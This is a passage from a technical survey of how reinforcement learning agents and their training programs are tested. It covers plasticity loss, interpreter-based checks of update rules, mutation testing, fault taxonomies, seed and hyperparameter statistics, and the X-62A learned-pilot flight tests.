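Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated walking and running tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations or actions. On the two harder tasks, agents with periodic resets learned better than plain SAC. Across all three tasks, the advantage of resets grew as the observations became noisier. On the four-legged running task, most of the runs that never improved on random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise made this outcome more common. On the easiest task, noisier observations instead left the networks more plastic, perhaps because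 the noise kept the agents from settling early on a simple way of moving.

Lost plasticity was only part of the explanation. The worst case was plain SAC on the four-legged task under heavy noise, where the agent's estimates of future reward grew out of control and training never recovered. The loss of plasticity was greatest very early in training. The agents learned from scratch for a million steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a trained agent would change over years of use.

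### Combining the two kinds of test

Biagiola and Tonella use "plasticity" for the whole system's ability to adapt to a changed environment, whereas Nikishin and colleagues mean the network's ability to learn from new data. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines it more broadly, as the extent to which an agent's observations affect its actions. By that definition, a finished policy that reacts to its sensors has some plasticity even if it never learns again, but the fixed lists of button presses from the Super Mario Bros. tests have none.

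When an agent fails to adapt in AlphaTest, its network may have lost plasticity. It may instead have needed more time, or the cart may have become too heavy for any controller. The agent may also have explored too little. Biagiola and Tonella began DQN's retraining with the low rate of random actions from the end of its original training, often about 1 percent, to protect what it had already learned. AlphaTest can't distinguish these causes because it records only whether the agent reached the pass mark.

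Network measures such as a dormant-unit count or a value of P can show that a network is losing its ability to learn, but not how much extra weight on the cart would be too much for it. AlphaTest records none of these measures. Plasticine's scenarios test agents on changes of scenery and task, but its six measures don't include an adaptation frontier.

A tester could combine the two approaches at the frontier by taking a configuration where the agent failed to adapt, training a new agent on it from scratch, and retraining a copy of the old agent on it after plasticity injection. If the injected copy succeeded, that would suggest the old agent had lost plasticity. If the new agent also failed, the configuration might simply be too hard. Repeating the whole map after each long period of use would show whether the region the agent can adapt to is shrinking.

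The computing time would be a serious obstacle. For SAC on MountainCar, one search with two parameters took 2.7 hours, while the original training took 2.8 minutes. At the same ratio, a single map for a controller that takes a week to train would take more than a year.

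## Testing the program that does the training

When an agent learns slowly or fails to adapt, the cause may be a bug in the program that trains it. Such bugs are hard to notice because the agent often still learns, but less well. Training also involves chance, so a correct program can produce an equally poor agent in an unlucky run.

Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues measured how hard it is to find bugs in reinforcement learning programs in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024). They planted five bugs in a short program that trains a deep Q-learning agent on CartPole, then asked 15 people who work on reinforcement learning to find them. None of the bugs crashed the program, and one made the rate of random exploration fall much too quickly. Although the researchers had marked where the bugs were in the code, participants diagnosed an average of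 only 0.87 bugs in 15 minutes, and six found none.

The usual warning signs in machine learning are also less reliable in reinforcement learning. A network that learns from a fixed set of examples should make smaller errors as it trains, but an agent's training data change as it improves, so its error can rise while it gets better at the task.

### An update rule as a specification

Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) at the IT University of Copenhagen set out to test the training program directly, without judging the policy it produces. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* specifies *temporal-difference learning*, a family of algorithms that update the agent's estimate of an action's value after one or a few steps, without waiting for the episode to end. The work is also a chapter of Ghaffari's doctoral thesis, *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement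 Learning* (2024).

In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table Q with one value for each combination of state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ G − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards G, the new estimate of the return. The algorithms differ in how they calculate G:

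| Algorithm | G |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest value in s′ |
| SARSA | r + γ × the value of the action the agent takes next |
| Expected SARSA | r + γ × the average value in s′, weighted by how likely each action is |

In SARSA, the agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random.

Varshosaz and colleagues designed a small language in which one line defines each of these updates:

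SARSA: sample_γ Update_α sample
Expected SARSA: sample_γ Update_α expectation
Two-step SARSA: sample_γ sample_γ Update_α sample

Each "sample" before "Update" stands for one step in the environment. The last word specifies how to estimate all later rewards, from one chosen action or from the average over all actions. An interpreter, a program that reads such a line and carries it out, then calculates what the update should be. Testers compare its answer with the training program's. Compiler engineers have long used interpreters as oracles in this way. One interpreter can serve many learning algorithms. For Q-learning, the group uses SARSA's line with ε set to 0, because an agent that never acts at random always takes the action with the highest value.

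### Finding a wrong discount factor

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the current value of Q(s, a) is 10. The agent receives a reward of 2 and arrives in a state where *left* has the value 20 and *right* has the value 12. The correct Q-learning update is

G = 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20
new value = 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 15

If the programmer forgets to multiply by γ, which amounts to setting it to 1, the result is

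G = 2 + 20 = 22
new value = 10 + 0.5 × (22 − 10) = 16

The number 16 doesn't look suspicious, and it would pass most of the group's tests. The table still has an entry for every state and action, no value has become infinite, and the agent still explores at the intended rate. Only the comparison with the interpreter, which gives 15, reveals the bug.

The test can't distinguish the two versions of the program on a table full of zeros, where training commonly starts, because both would calculate 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The group therefore runs its tests on randomly generated tables. The comparison also can't detect a bad discount factor. If the developer sets γ to 0.5 in both the program and the interpreter, the two answers will agree.

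SARSA's result depends on chance. With ε at 0.1, the agent in the example goes left next with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05, so a correct program usually produces 15 and occasionally 11.4. The test therefore runs both the program and the interpreter many times and checks that the average difference is close to zero. The correct average is 14.82, and a program that left out γ would average 15.8.

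A test that compares only averages can miss some bugs. Expected SARSA gives exactly 14.82 every time, while SARSA's rule gives that value only on average, so code that used SARSA's rule by mistake could pass. The agent would still learn, but its estimates would fluctuate more. Varshosaz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't compare variances, which would take much more computation. They also had to set the pass threshold by trial and error, because a strict one sometimes fails correct code and a loose one misses bugs.

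### Errors in the task itself

In the group's experience, the task definition causes more problems than the learning algorithm. Many people run the same algorithm and find its bugs, but each new task needs new code for its states, transitions and rewards.

Six tests apply to any task written with the group's library. They check, for instance, that an episode doesn't start in a final state and that every step leads to a state the agent can represent. Developers add tests for rules specific to one task.

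One of the group's tasks is a car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. The standard formula for its position after a time δ is

p′ = p + vδ + aδ²/2

where v is its speed and a is negative when it brakes. With v = 1, a = −10 and δ = 1, the new position is p + 1 − 5, so braking has moved the car four units backwards. The formula applies only until the car stops, and the simulator has to check for that. The group made this mistake in its first version of the task and wrote a test for it, which requires that a car moving forwards never ends up further back after braking. The testing library then generates hundreds of combinations of position, speed and braking force and checks the rule on each. Software engineers call this *property-based testing*.

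### How many planted bugs the tests found

The group used *mutation testing* to evaluate the tests. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "true" with "false" or altering a comparison. Each changed program is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if at least one of them fails. Surviving mutants point to gaps in the tests.

Ghaffari reports that the tests killed at least 90 percent of the mutants in six of the eight tasks. The generic tests alone killed almost half of all mutants, and they require no extra work from a task's developer. Across all eight tasks, the tests killed 167 of 194 valid mutants, or 86 percent. The lowest score was 73 percent, on the largest task, a controller for drinking-water pumps that the group had developed with a water company. Some of its mutants survived because the changed conditions overlapped with the original ones, so a test could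 not tell them apart. In other tasks, the tests often lacked extreme input values.

These scores cover only the tests of the tasks, not the tests of the learning algorithms. The algorithms are mostly arithmetic, which the mutation tool could not alter in Scala, the programming language the group used. The group therefore wrote a script that swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in SARSA and Expected SARSA, producing 11 mutants. The compiler rejected five, and the tests killed the other six. All six had a plus or minus sign reversed, which is a cruder mistake than a missing discount factor.

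The specification also covers only agents that store their values in a table. The group left for future work the specification of neural network updates, which change many weights at once.

### Mutation testing for deep reinforcement learning

Mutation testing can also measure how good the tests of a trained agent are. A mutation testing tool plants a bug in the training program, trains an agent with it, and checks whether the tests distinguish this agent from a normal one. The result depends on which bugs the tool plants and how large a difference counts.

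In 2022, Lu and co-workers proposed an early set of mutations for reinforcement learning. They did not base the mutations on recorded faults, and they judged each mutant from a single training run. In 2023, Tambon and co-workers introduced RLMutation, which drew on earlier mutation tools and catalogues of real faults. It can distort the agent's observations, omit the signal that an episode has ended, or change the network's layers, and it can combine several mutations. Tambon and co-workers found that whether a mutant survives can depend on the rule for counting it as killed.

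Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *µPRL*, derived 15 types of mutation from faults that developers had reported and implemented eight. These include changing the discount factor, shortening the training, and altering how long the agent collects experience before it starts to learn. Their rule for killing a mutant takes the randomness of training into account:

1. Train ten agents with the original program and ten with the mutant. Pair them so that both agents in a pair use the same random seed.
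2. Run both agents in each pair on the tests and count their failures.
3. Use Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a difference would be if the two agents were equally good. The difference counts if this probability is below 5 percent.
4. Discard pairs in which the mutant fails less often than the original.
5. Kill the mutant if the difference counts in at least half of the remaining pairs.

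Suppose the original agent fails 2 of 50 tests. If the mutant fails 8, the probability is 9 percent, and the pair doesn't count towards a kill. If it fails 10, the probability is 3 percent, and the pair does count.

Thomas and colleagues also replayed the original agents' training episodes with each mutant and set aside the mutants that still showed no clear difference. For PPO on CartPole, they set aside four of the five altered discount factors they tried. Running the finished agents would therefore have revealed little about these changes, whereas a direct test of the update can detect a wrong discount factor after one step.

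The experiment compared weak and strong tests. The weak tests were the 50 of 200 random starting conditions that the original agent handled most easily. The strong tests were 100 starting conditions chosen by a failure predictor like the one in Uesato and colleagues' method. The table gives average kill rates as percentages. TQC is a learning algorithm related to SAC.

| Task and algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests |
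|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66 | 71 |
| CartPole, PPO | 45 | 55 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 31 | 77 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8 | 73 |
| Parking, SAC | 20 | 95 |
| Parking, TQC | 3 | 53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0 | 17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5 | 10 |

RLMutation's mutants were much easier to kill. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, the weak tests killed 83 to 100 percent of them, and the strong tests did no better overall. A developer would have learned almost nothing about a test suite's quality from these mutants.

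The difference between µPRL's weak and strong tests is partly due to the number of tests in each. If the original agent fails 4 percent of its tests and the mutant 16 percent, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09 with 50 tests but only about 0.01 with 100. The strong tests also benefited from a separate predictor for each mutant. The comparison didn't include ordinary random tests, so it doesn't show whether µPRL can detect smaller differences in quality. On Humanoid, even the strong tests missed most of the mutants.

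The method takes a lot of computing time, since each mutant requires ten training runs. The published experiments included about 1,700 trained mutants.

### The faults developers report

Mutations are useful only if they resemble mistakes people make. In 2022, Nikanjam and colleagues published a taxonomy of faults in reinforcement learning programs. They studied 761 items from the programming forum Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub, and sorted the faults into 11 categories. Thomas and colleagues say this taxonomy mainly records mistakes made when writing an algorithm from scratch. Their own taxonomy covers mistakes made by developers who use an existing library. They examined 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow. The GitHub items came from 43 projects that used the library StableBaselines3.

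The counts in their taxonomy add up to 112 faults, of which 35 concern the reward function. The most common were:

| Fault | Reports |
|---|---|
| Poorly designed reward function | 15 |
| Reward not scaled to a suitable range | 7 |
| Unsuitable discount factor | 7 |
| Observations not scaled, or scaled badly | 7 |
| Unsuitable state space, such as one missing information the agent needs | 7 |
| Too little training | 6 |

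Only three reports concerned a wrong update. This fits the Copenhagen group's experience, but Thomas and colleagues deliberately left out faults that occur only when someone reimplements an algorithm. Forum posts also can't show how common silent faults are, because developers ask for help only after they notice a problem, and they may never notice a bug that makes training 10 percent slower.

### Warnings during training

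RLExplorer, the tool by Bouchoucha and colleagues, checks for signs of a fault while the agent trains. It records rewards, actions, network weights and other data, and compares them with how training normally develops. It warns the developer, for example, if exploration falls too sharply or the agent keeps repeating the same actions. For agents that learn Q-values, it also recalculates the update target and compares it with the program's, much as the Copenhagen tests do.

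To test RLExplorer, the team searched 426 Stack Overflow posts for faulty programs they could reproduce. They found only 11, containing 12 faults. RLExplorer diagnosed ten of the faults, or 83 percent, and increased the running time by 16 percent on average. It detected a discount factor wrongly set to 1, but in another program it missed an error in the calculation of the discounted reward, which it doesn't check because developers can calculate it in several valid ways. It did warn that the agent's uncertainty in that program was not falling and that its reward was still far from the maximum. The other fault it missed was a missing ReLU.

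Nine of the 11 programs trained an agent on CartPole, so the result may not hold for larger systems. The team also could not measure how often the tool gives false warnings, because forum posts rarely list every fault in a program. The tool gave extra warnings about the faulty programs, and the team judged most of these relevant to the known fault.

The 15 participants in the debugging study worked for 15 minutes without RLExplorer, then for ten minutes with it. With the tool, they diagnosed 3.13 more bugs on average, and 47 percent of participants had found all five by the end. The team compared these two periods to claim that participants made 3.6 times as many diagnoses with the tool. Everyone used the tool second, when they already knew the program, so the study can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice. But most participants had made so little progress without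 the tool that practice is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Faults between programs

Some faults occur because two programs that each work correctly interpret the data they exchange differently. Thomas and colleagues found five reports of end-of-episode flags that were set incorrectly. When the pole falls in CartPole, no more reward is possible, so the update should use only the last reward. If the episode instead ends at the time limit, the pole is still up, so the update should normally include the value of continuing.

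With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, balancing the pole forever is worth 100. The correct target for a balanced pole is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the simulator reports a timeout as a fall, the target is 1, and the agent learns that a well-balanced pole is almost worthless. A test of the update alone would pass, because the update correctly handles the flag it receives. To find the fault, a tester has to run the simulator and the training program together and check what happens at a timeout. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about faults of this kind.

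Developers can also compare two libraries that implement the same algorithm, but a difference doesn't show which one is wrong. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) challenges the common belief that such implementations are interchangeable.

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examined problems users reported in seven open-source training frameworks, including TRL, which developers use to train language models. A keyword search of 7,075 issues and discussions produced 648 matches. Most were ordinary bugs, questions or feature requests, and only 48 reported a failure seen in a training run. In 23 of these, the user described a collapse, such as a reward that fell to zero, but named no cause.

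The cause users named most often, in 12 reports, was a mismatch between two calculations of the same probability. Large systems often use one program to generate the agent's actions and another to update its network. Many learning algorithms compare an action's probability now with its probability when the agent chose it, to allow for changes in the policy since then. If the policy hasn't changed but the first program calculates 0.50 and the second 0.55, the update treats the action as 10 percent more likely than before. Small differences in rounding can cause such a mismatch, so each program can pass its own tests while the training fails.

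## Tuning, random seeds and what a reported score means

Even a training program with no bugs produces a different agent each time it runs. The program uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, to explore and often to run the environment. A number called the *seed* determines which random numbers it gets. The developer chooses the *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. A published score depends on the seed and the hyperparameters as well as the learning algorithm, although readers usually want to judge only the algorithm.

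### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, to run. They trained it ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, using the same code and hyperparameters but a different seed each time. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over all of training.

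The example doesn't show how often such a comparison would mislead, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those divisions will look more different than others. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also ran more trials and reported only the best few.

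The choice of code and network size also affected scores. With the same hyperparameters, three published implementations of TRPO earned average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. PPO earned 2,201 with a policy network of two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. A researcher who picks an implementation or network that performs poorly for a rival method can therefore make a new method look much better than it is.

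To detect a difference of Δ between two algorithms, the usual formula for the number of runs each one needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores between seeds. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, gives a σ of about 5 percentage points. At that value, a researcher needs 16 seeds per method to confirm a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 and 99 for a gain of 2.

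### Summarising a handful of runs

Few researchers can do that many runs. Training five agents on each of more than 50 Atari games takes over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues looked for better ways to summarize results from a few runs. They first put the scores from every game on a common scale, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is an average human's score.

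Suppose eight runs score

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.1, 6.4

The mean is 1.2, which is better than human, but two thirds of the total comes from a single run. The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth scores, is 0.4. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores, here two at each end, and averages the rest:

(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.5

If the top score were 3.2 instead of 6.4, the mean would drop to 0.8, but the median and interquartile mean would stay the same. If the scores of 0.1 and 0.2 both fell to 0, the median would still be 0.4, while the interquartile mean would fall to 0.45. The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median does, so it varies less from one set of runs to another.

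Agarwal and colleagues also want researchers to report an interval instead of a single number. They use the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the scores:

1. Draw eight scores at random from the eight, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the new set. If the draw gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, it is 0.575.
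3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

When the runs cover several games, the program draws runs separately for each game. In the team's checks, the intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three.

A *performance profile* shows the whole spread of scores. For every score τ, it gives the share of runs that did better:

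F(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ) / (number of runs)

In the example, F(0.25) is 5/8 and F(1) is 2/8. If one algorithm's curve is never below another's, the first algorithm is at least as good at every level. In practice, the curves often cross.

The interquartile mean ignores the worst quarter of the runs, which is a drawback for anyone concerned with safety. In the example, the two worst agents could have crashed immediately without changing the result. The profile would show these failures, and so would the *optimality gap*, another of the team's measures. It is the average shortfall from a target score, and scores above the target don't offset poor ones. With a target of 1, the gap in the example is 0.49.

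### Published results under closer examination

Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent may play each game for only two to three hours. They trained five published algorithms 100 times per game. Most earlier results came from three or five runs, but it took 50 to 100 runs for the median's interval to become acceptably narrow.

Some of the published rankings were probably wrong. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm called DER, but the larger experiment strongly favoured DER. CURL's published score was based on the highest result an agent reached, whereas most researchers report results from the end of training. Under CURL's rule, DER scored far above CURL's published figure. On Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels, several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating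 the older algorithm they were compared with on a randomly chosen game.

An interval from very few runs can mislead. *CRAX* (2026), a set of tasks for comparing safe learning methods, trained agents with 20 seeds per task. With only three of those seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training and didn't show which method was better. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them.

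### Settings that suit only a few seeds

Tuning adds a bias that confidence intervals can't correct. Suppose a developer tries 20 hyperparameter settings that are all equally good, with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 between seeds. If each setting gets one run, the best of the 20 will score about 137 on average. The developer will choose that setting, but it will average 100 on new seeds. With five runs per setting, the best average will still be about 117. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes estimating the maximum of a random quantity as the main difficulty in measuring a tuned system's best performance. It also notes that reinforcement learning has no general equivalent of cross-validation. Other kinds of machine learning usually use cross-validation to choose settings, testing each candidate on data held back from training.

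Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much this matters. They tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum, in which the agent has to swing a pendulum up and keep it upright. They used three automated methods:

- Random search tries random combinations of settings and keeps the best.
- DEHB gives many combinations a short training run, continues with the most promising ones, and creates new combinations from those.
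- PB2 trains several agents at once. From time to time, it replaces the worst with copies of the best and changes the copies' settings.

Each method had a budget of ten full training runs. The table shows the average return with its sign reversed, so lower is better, when the methods were tuned on a single seed. "New" results come from training with the chosen settings on ten other seeds.

| | Acrobot, tuning seed | Acrobot, new | Pendulum, tuning seed | Pendulum, new |
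|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |
| DEHB | 71 | 341 | 112 | 151 |
| PB2 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 841 |

On Acrobot, where the agent loses one point per step, an agent trained with DEHB's settings finished in about 71 steps on the tuning seed. On new seeds, agents with the same settings took 341 steps on average. A paper that compared its own method's score on the tuning seed with a rival's score on new seeds would appear to show a large improvement even if the two methods were equally good.

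Eimer and colleagues found that the best single runs sometimes come from unstable settings that do badly on most seeds. Judging each setting by its average over several seeds should expose these. With three tuning seeds, random search's score on new Acrobot seeds, where lower is better, improved from 137 to 99, but DEHB's worsened from 341 to 381. With five tuning seeds, all three methods did worse on new seeds than with three, on both tasks. The researchers suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. They still recommend at least five tuning seeds, though their table doesn't support this. The results varied so much between repetitions that the best number of tuning seeds remains unclear.

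However many seeds are used for tuning, the final score has to come from different ones, just as exam questions are kept out of practice papers. If a task has separate training and test levels, the final score also has to come from levels that were not used for tuning.

### Grid search and automated tuning

Many researchers tune by *grid search*, in which they list a few values for each hyperparameter and try every combination. Seven hyperparameters with three values each require 3⁷ = 2,187 runs. Grid search also wastes runs on hyperparameters that make little difference. If only the learning rate matters, a grid of three learning rates and three values of another hyperparameter tests only three learning rates in nine runs, whereas random search, which draws new values for every run, tests nine.

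Eimer and colleagues found that nearly all hyperparameters matter, although researchers often tune only two or three to reduce the number of runs. They varied one hyperparameter at a time in 126 experiments. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of them.

They then compared automated tuning with settings other researchers had tuned by hand. Three tasks involved controlling simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator, and three were Procgen games. Each automated method got either 16 or 64 full training runs and used five tuning seeds. The table gives average returns on ten new seeds, so higher is better.

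| | Tuned by hand | Random search, 16 runs | Random search, 64 runs | DEHB, 16 runs | DEHB, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 5,165 | 669 | 4,288 | 4,696 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,904 | 3,646 | 950 | 4,928 | 8,039 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 753 | 325 | 3,167 | 5,205 |
| Bigfish | 6.8 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Climber | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Plunder | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

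Random search did worse with 64 runs than with 16 on all six tasks. On Ant, the settings it found with 64 runs averaged 6,344 on the tuning seeds and 669 on new ones. A longer search gives a method more chances to find settings that happen to suit the tuning seeds.

Only the automated methods had equal budgets. Eimer and colleagues left grid search out of that comparison because earlier work had shown it scales poorly. The hand-tuned Procgen settings came from a grid search of 810 runs, more than 12 times the 64 runs in DEHB's larger budget, and the Brax developers hadn't reported how they chose theirs. With 64 runs, DEHB averaged higher than the hand-tuned settings on four of the six tasks and lower on Climber and Plunder.

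The paper still ranks DEHB first on Procgen because it counts any method within one standard deviation of the best as tied for first. With only three tuning runs per method, the evidence for a difference between methods is weak. It is clearer that DEHB saves computation, since it nearly matched the results of a far larger grid search.

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving a new method and its baselines the same tuning budget. They also provide a checklist for reporting the range of settings searched, the budget, and the seeds used for tuning and for testing. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a new algorithm scored higher because it was better or because its developers spent longer tuning it.

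### Whether good settings carry over to other tasks

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested up to about 200 settings for each of ten algorithms on each of 114 datasets. In 92 percent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, the choice of settings affected the score more than the random seed did. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of settings and the seed affected the score about equally. The algorithms learn from recorded data without acting in the environment, so these figures may not hold for agents that explore.

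Tuning also changed which algorithm looked best. The algorithm BCQ was ahead of IQL with settings based on the original papers, but behind it after tuning. Most of the improvement on robot-control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. The ranking also depended on the choice of tasks. When the team drew 10 to 15 of the 57 robot-control datasets at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 20 to 25 percent of the time.

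Most algorithms depended mainly on one to three hyperparameters, but which ones mattered often differed between datasets. For ACT, which predicts several actions at a time, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the action sequence mattered more on some datasets. Omi and colleagues report that they could still derive good default settings from the whole collection. Defaults like these can reduce the tuning a new task needs, but they may not be the best settings for it.

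Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each task. They put the scores on a common scale and calculate

sensitivity = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score with the best single setting for all tasks)

Suppose an algorithm has three possible settings and runs on two tasks:

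| | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Setting B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Setting C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With separate tuning, the developer uses setting A for Swimmer and setting B for HalfCheetah, and the average score is 0.95. The best single setting for both is C, which averages 0.8. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.15.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO with and without several kinds of *normalisation*, which rescales numbers during training and is supposed to make tuning easier. They tested each version with 625 settings on five simulated robots and repeated each combination 200 times, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. Three of the versions rescaled the *advantage*, the estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. All three scored higher after tuning but were also more sensitive, and in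 two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. No version both scored higher and was less sensitive than plain PPO. A published improvement can therefore depend on tuning that a user with less computing power couldn't repeat.

The measure depends on the choice of tasks, so a researcher could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy ones. It also doesn't show how many hyperparameters need tuning, so Adkins and colleagues separately count how many a developer must tune per task to reach 95 percent of the best score. The number of hyperparameters in these algorithms keeps growing. By their count, DQN had 16 in 2013 and Rainbow, a successor from 2017, had 25.

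### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers follow this advice closely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both report interquartile means with bootstrap intervals and credit Agarwal and colleagues. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 200 tuning trials and at least 1,000 evaluation seeds, none of which were used for tuning. A thousand seeds are practical only if each run is short, and the main CRAX results use ten.

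These examples don't show how common good practice is. *What Broke & Why* claims that almost nobody runs the hundred or so seeds needed to confirm a 2-point gain, although many published gains are about that size. Better summaries show how uncertain a result is, but they can't make up for having too few runs.

### Testing an agent and evaluating a method

A policy test is about one trained agent with fixed weights. A claim that PPO is better than DQN is about all the agents that each method might produce, and running one agent for longer can't establish it. Suppose a researcher trains K agents and runs each for m episodes. The standard error of the overall average is

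√( σ_A² / K + σ_E² / (K × m) )

where σ_A is the standard deviation between agents and σ_E is the standard deviation between one agent's episodes. With σ_A at 50 and σ_E at 100, three agents with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 28.9. Ten agents with 300 episodes each give 15.9 for the same number of episodes. For the three agents, even an unlimited number of episodes would leave the error at 28.9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same principle to language models, where testing one trained model on many prompts can't replace training it again with other seeds.

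For a developer who will release only one agent, the average over seeds matters less than how that agent behaves, which also varies from episode to episode. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studies that variation in individual Atari agents. The developer may reasonably train ten agents and release the best, but its score in the selection tests will be too high for the same reason that the best of 20 settings scored 137. The developer therefore needs fresh test cases to measure how good the chosen agent is. The result will apply only to that agent, not to others trained by the same program.

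Retuning changes the weights, which makes a new agent. The new agent may have a higher average return but fail in situations that the old one handled. Rerunning the situations where the old agent failed can't reveal these new failures, as Xu and colleagues' retest of the parking agent showed. A formal proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one either.

Developers can also tune for safety directly by having the tuning method minimise the number of failures instead of the negative return. The test cases used to count failures then become part of the tuning, as the tuning seeds do, so the final check needs different test cases.

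## Learned pilots in a test aircraft

A retuned agent is a new agent, so developers have to test it again after each change. Engineers working on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, reprogrammed its learned pilots almost daily during test campaigns and flew them with people on board. This was possible because a separate safety system could take control from any agent.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

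DARPA, the US defence research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to develop software that pilots could trust in close-range air combat, or dogfighting. It first held a competition in simulation. DeMay, White and colleagues explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that the aim was to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The eight finalists' programs ranged from fixed rules to pure machine learning. One of them, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), switched between several policies for different parts of a fight. In August 2020, the winning agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the simulation.

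DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next, but skipped that phase when the X-62A became available. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The software for this runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan, a company that supports the aircraft. An agent sends commands to this software as it would to a simulated aircraft.

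Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company, one of the ACE teams, prepared its agents:

1. In simulation, the agents fight millions of dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Engineers then check their behaviour in detailed physical models.
2. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the agent runs with real aircraft hardware, so that engineers can find problems in the connections between them.
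3. In supervised flight, the agent controls the aircraft while a safety pilot watches.

The flights also increased the risk gradually. In December 2022, a real aircraft flew against simulated opponents, so a misjudged turn could not cause a mid-air collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and AFRL's own programme for longer-range combat.

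In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew the aircraft nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two aircraft that far apart on a head-on course would collide in 1.1 seconds.

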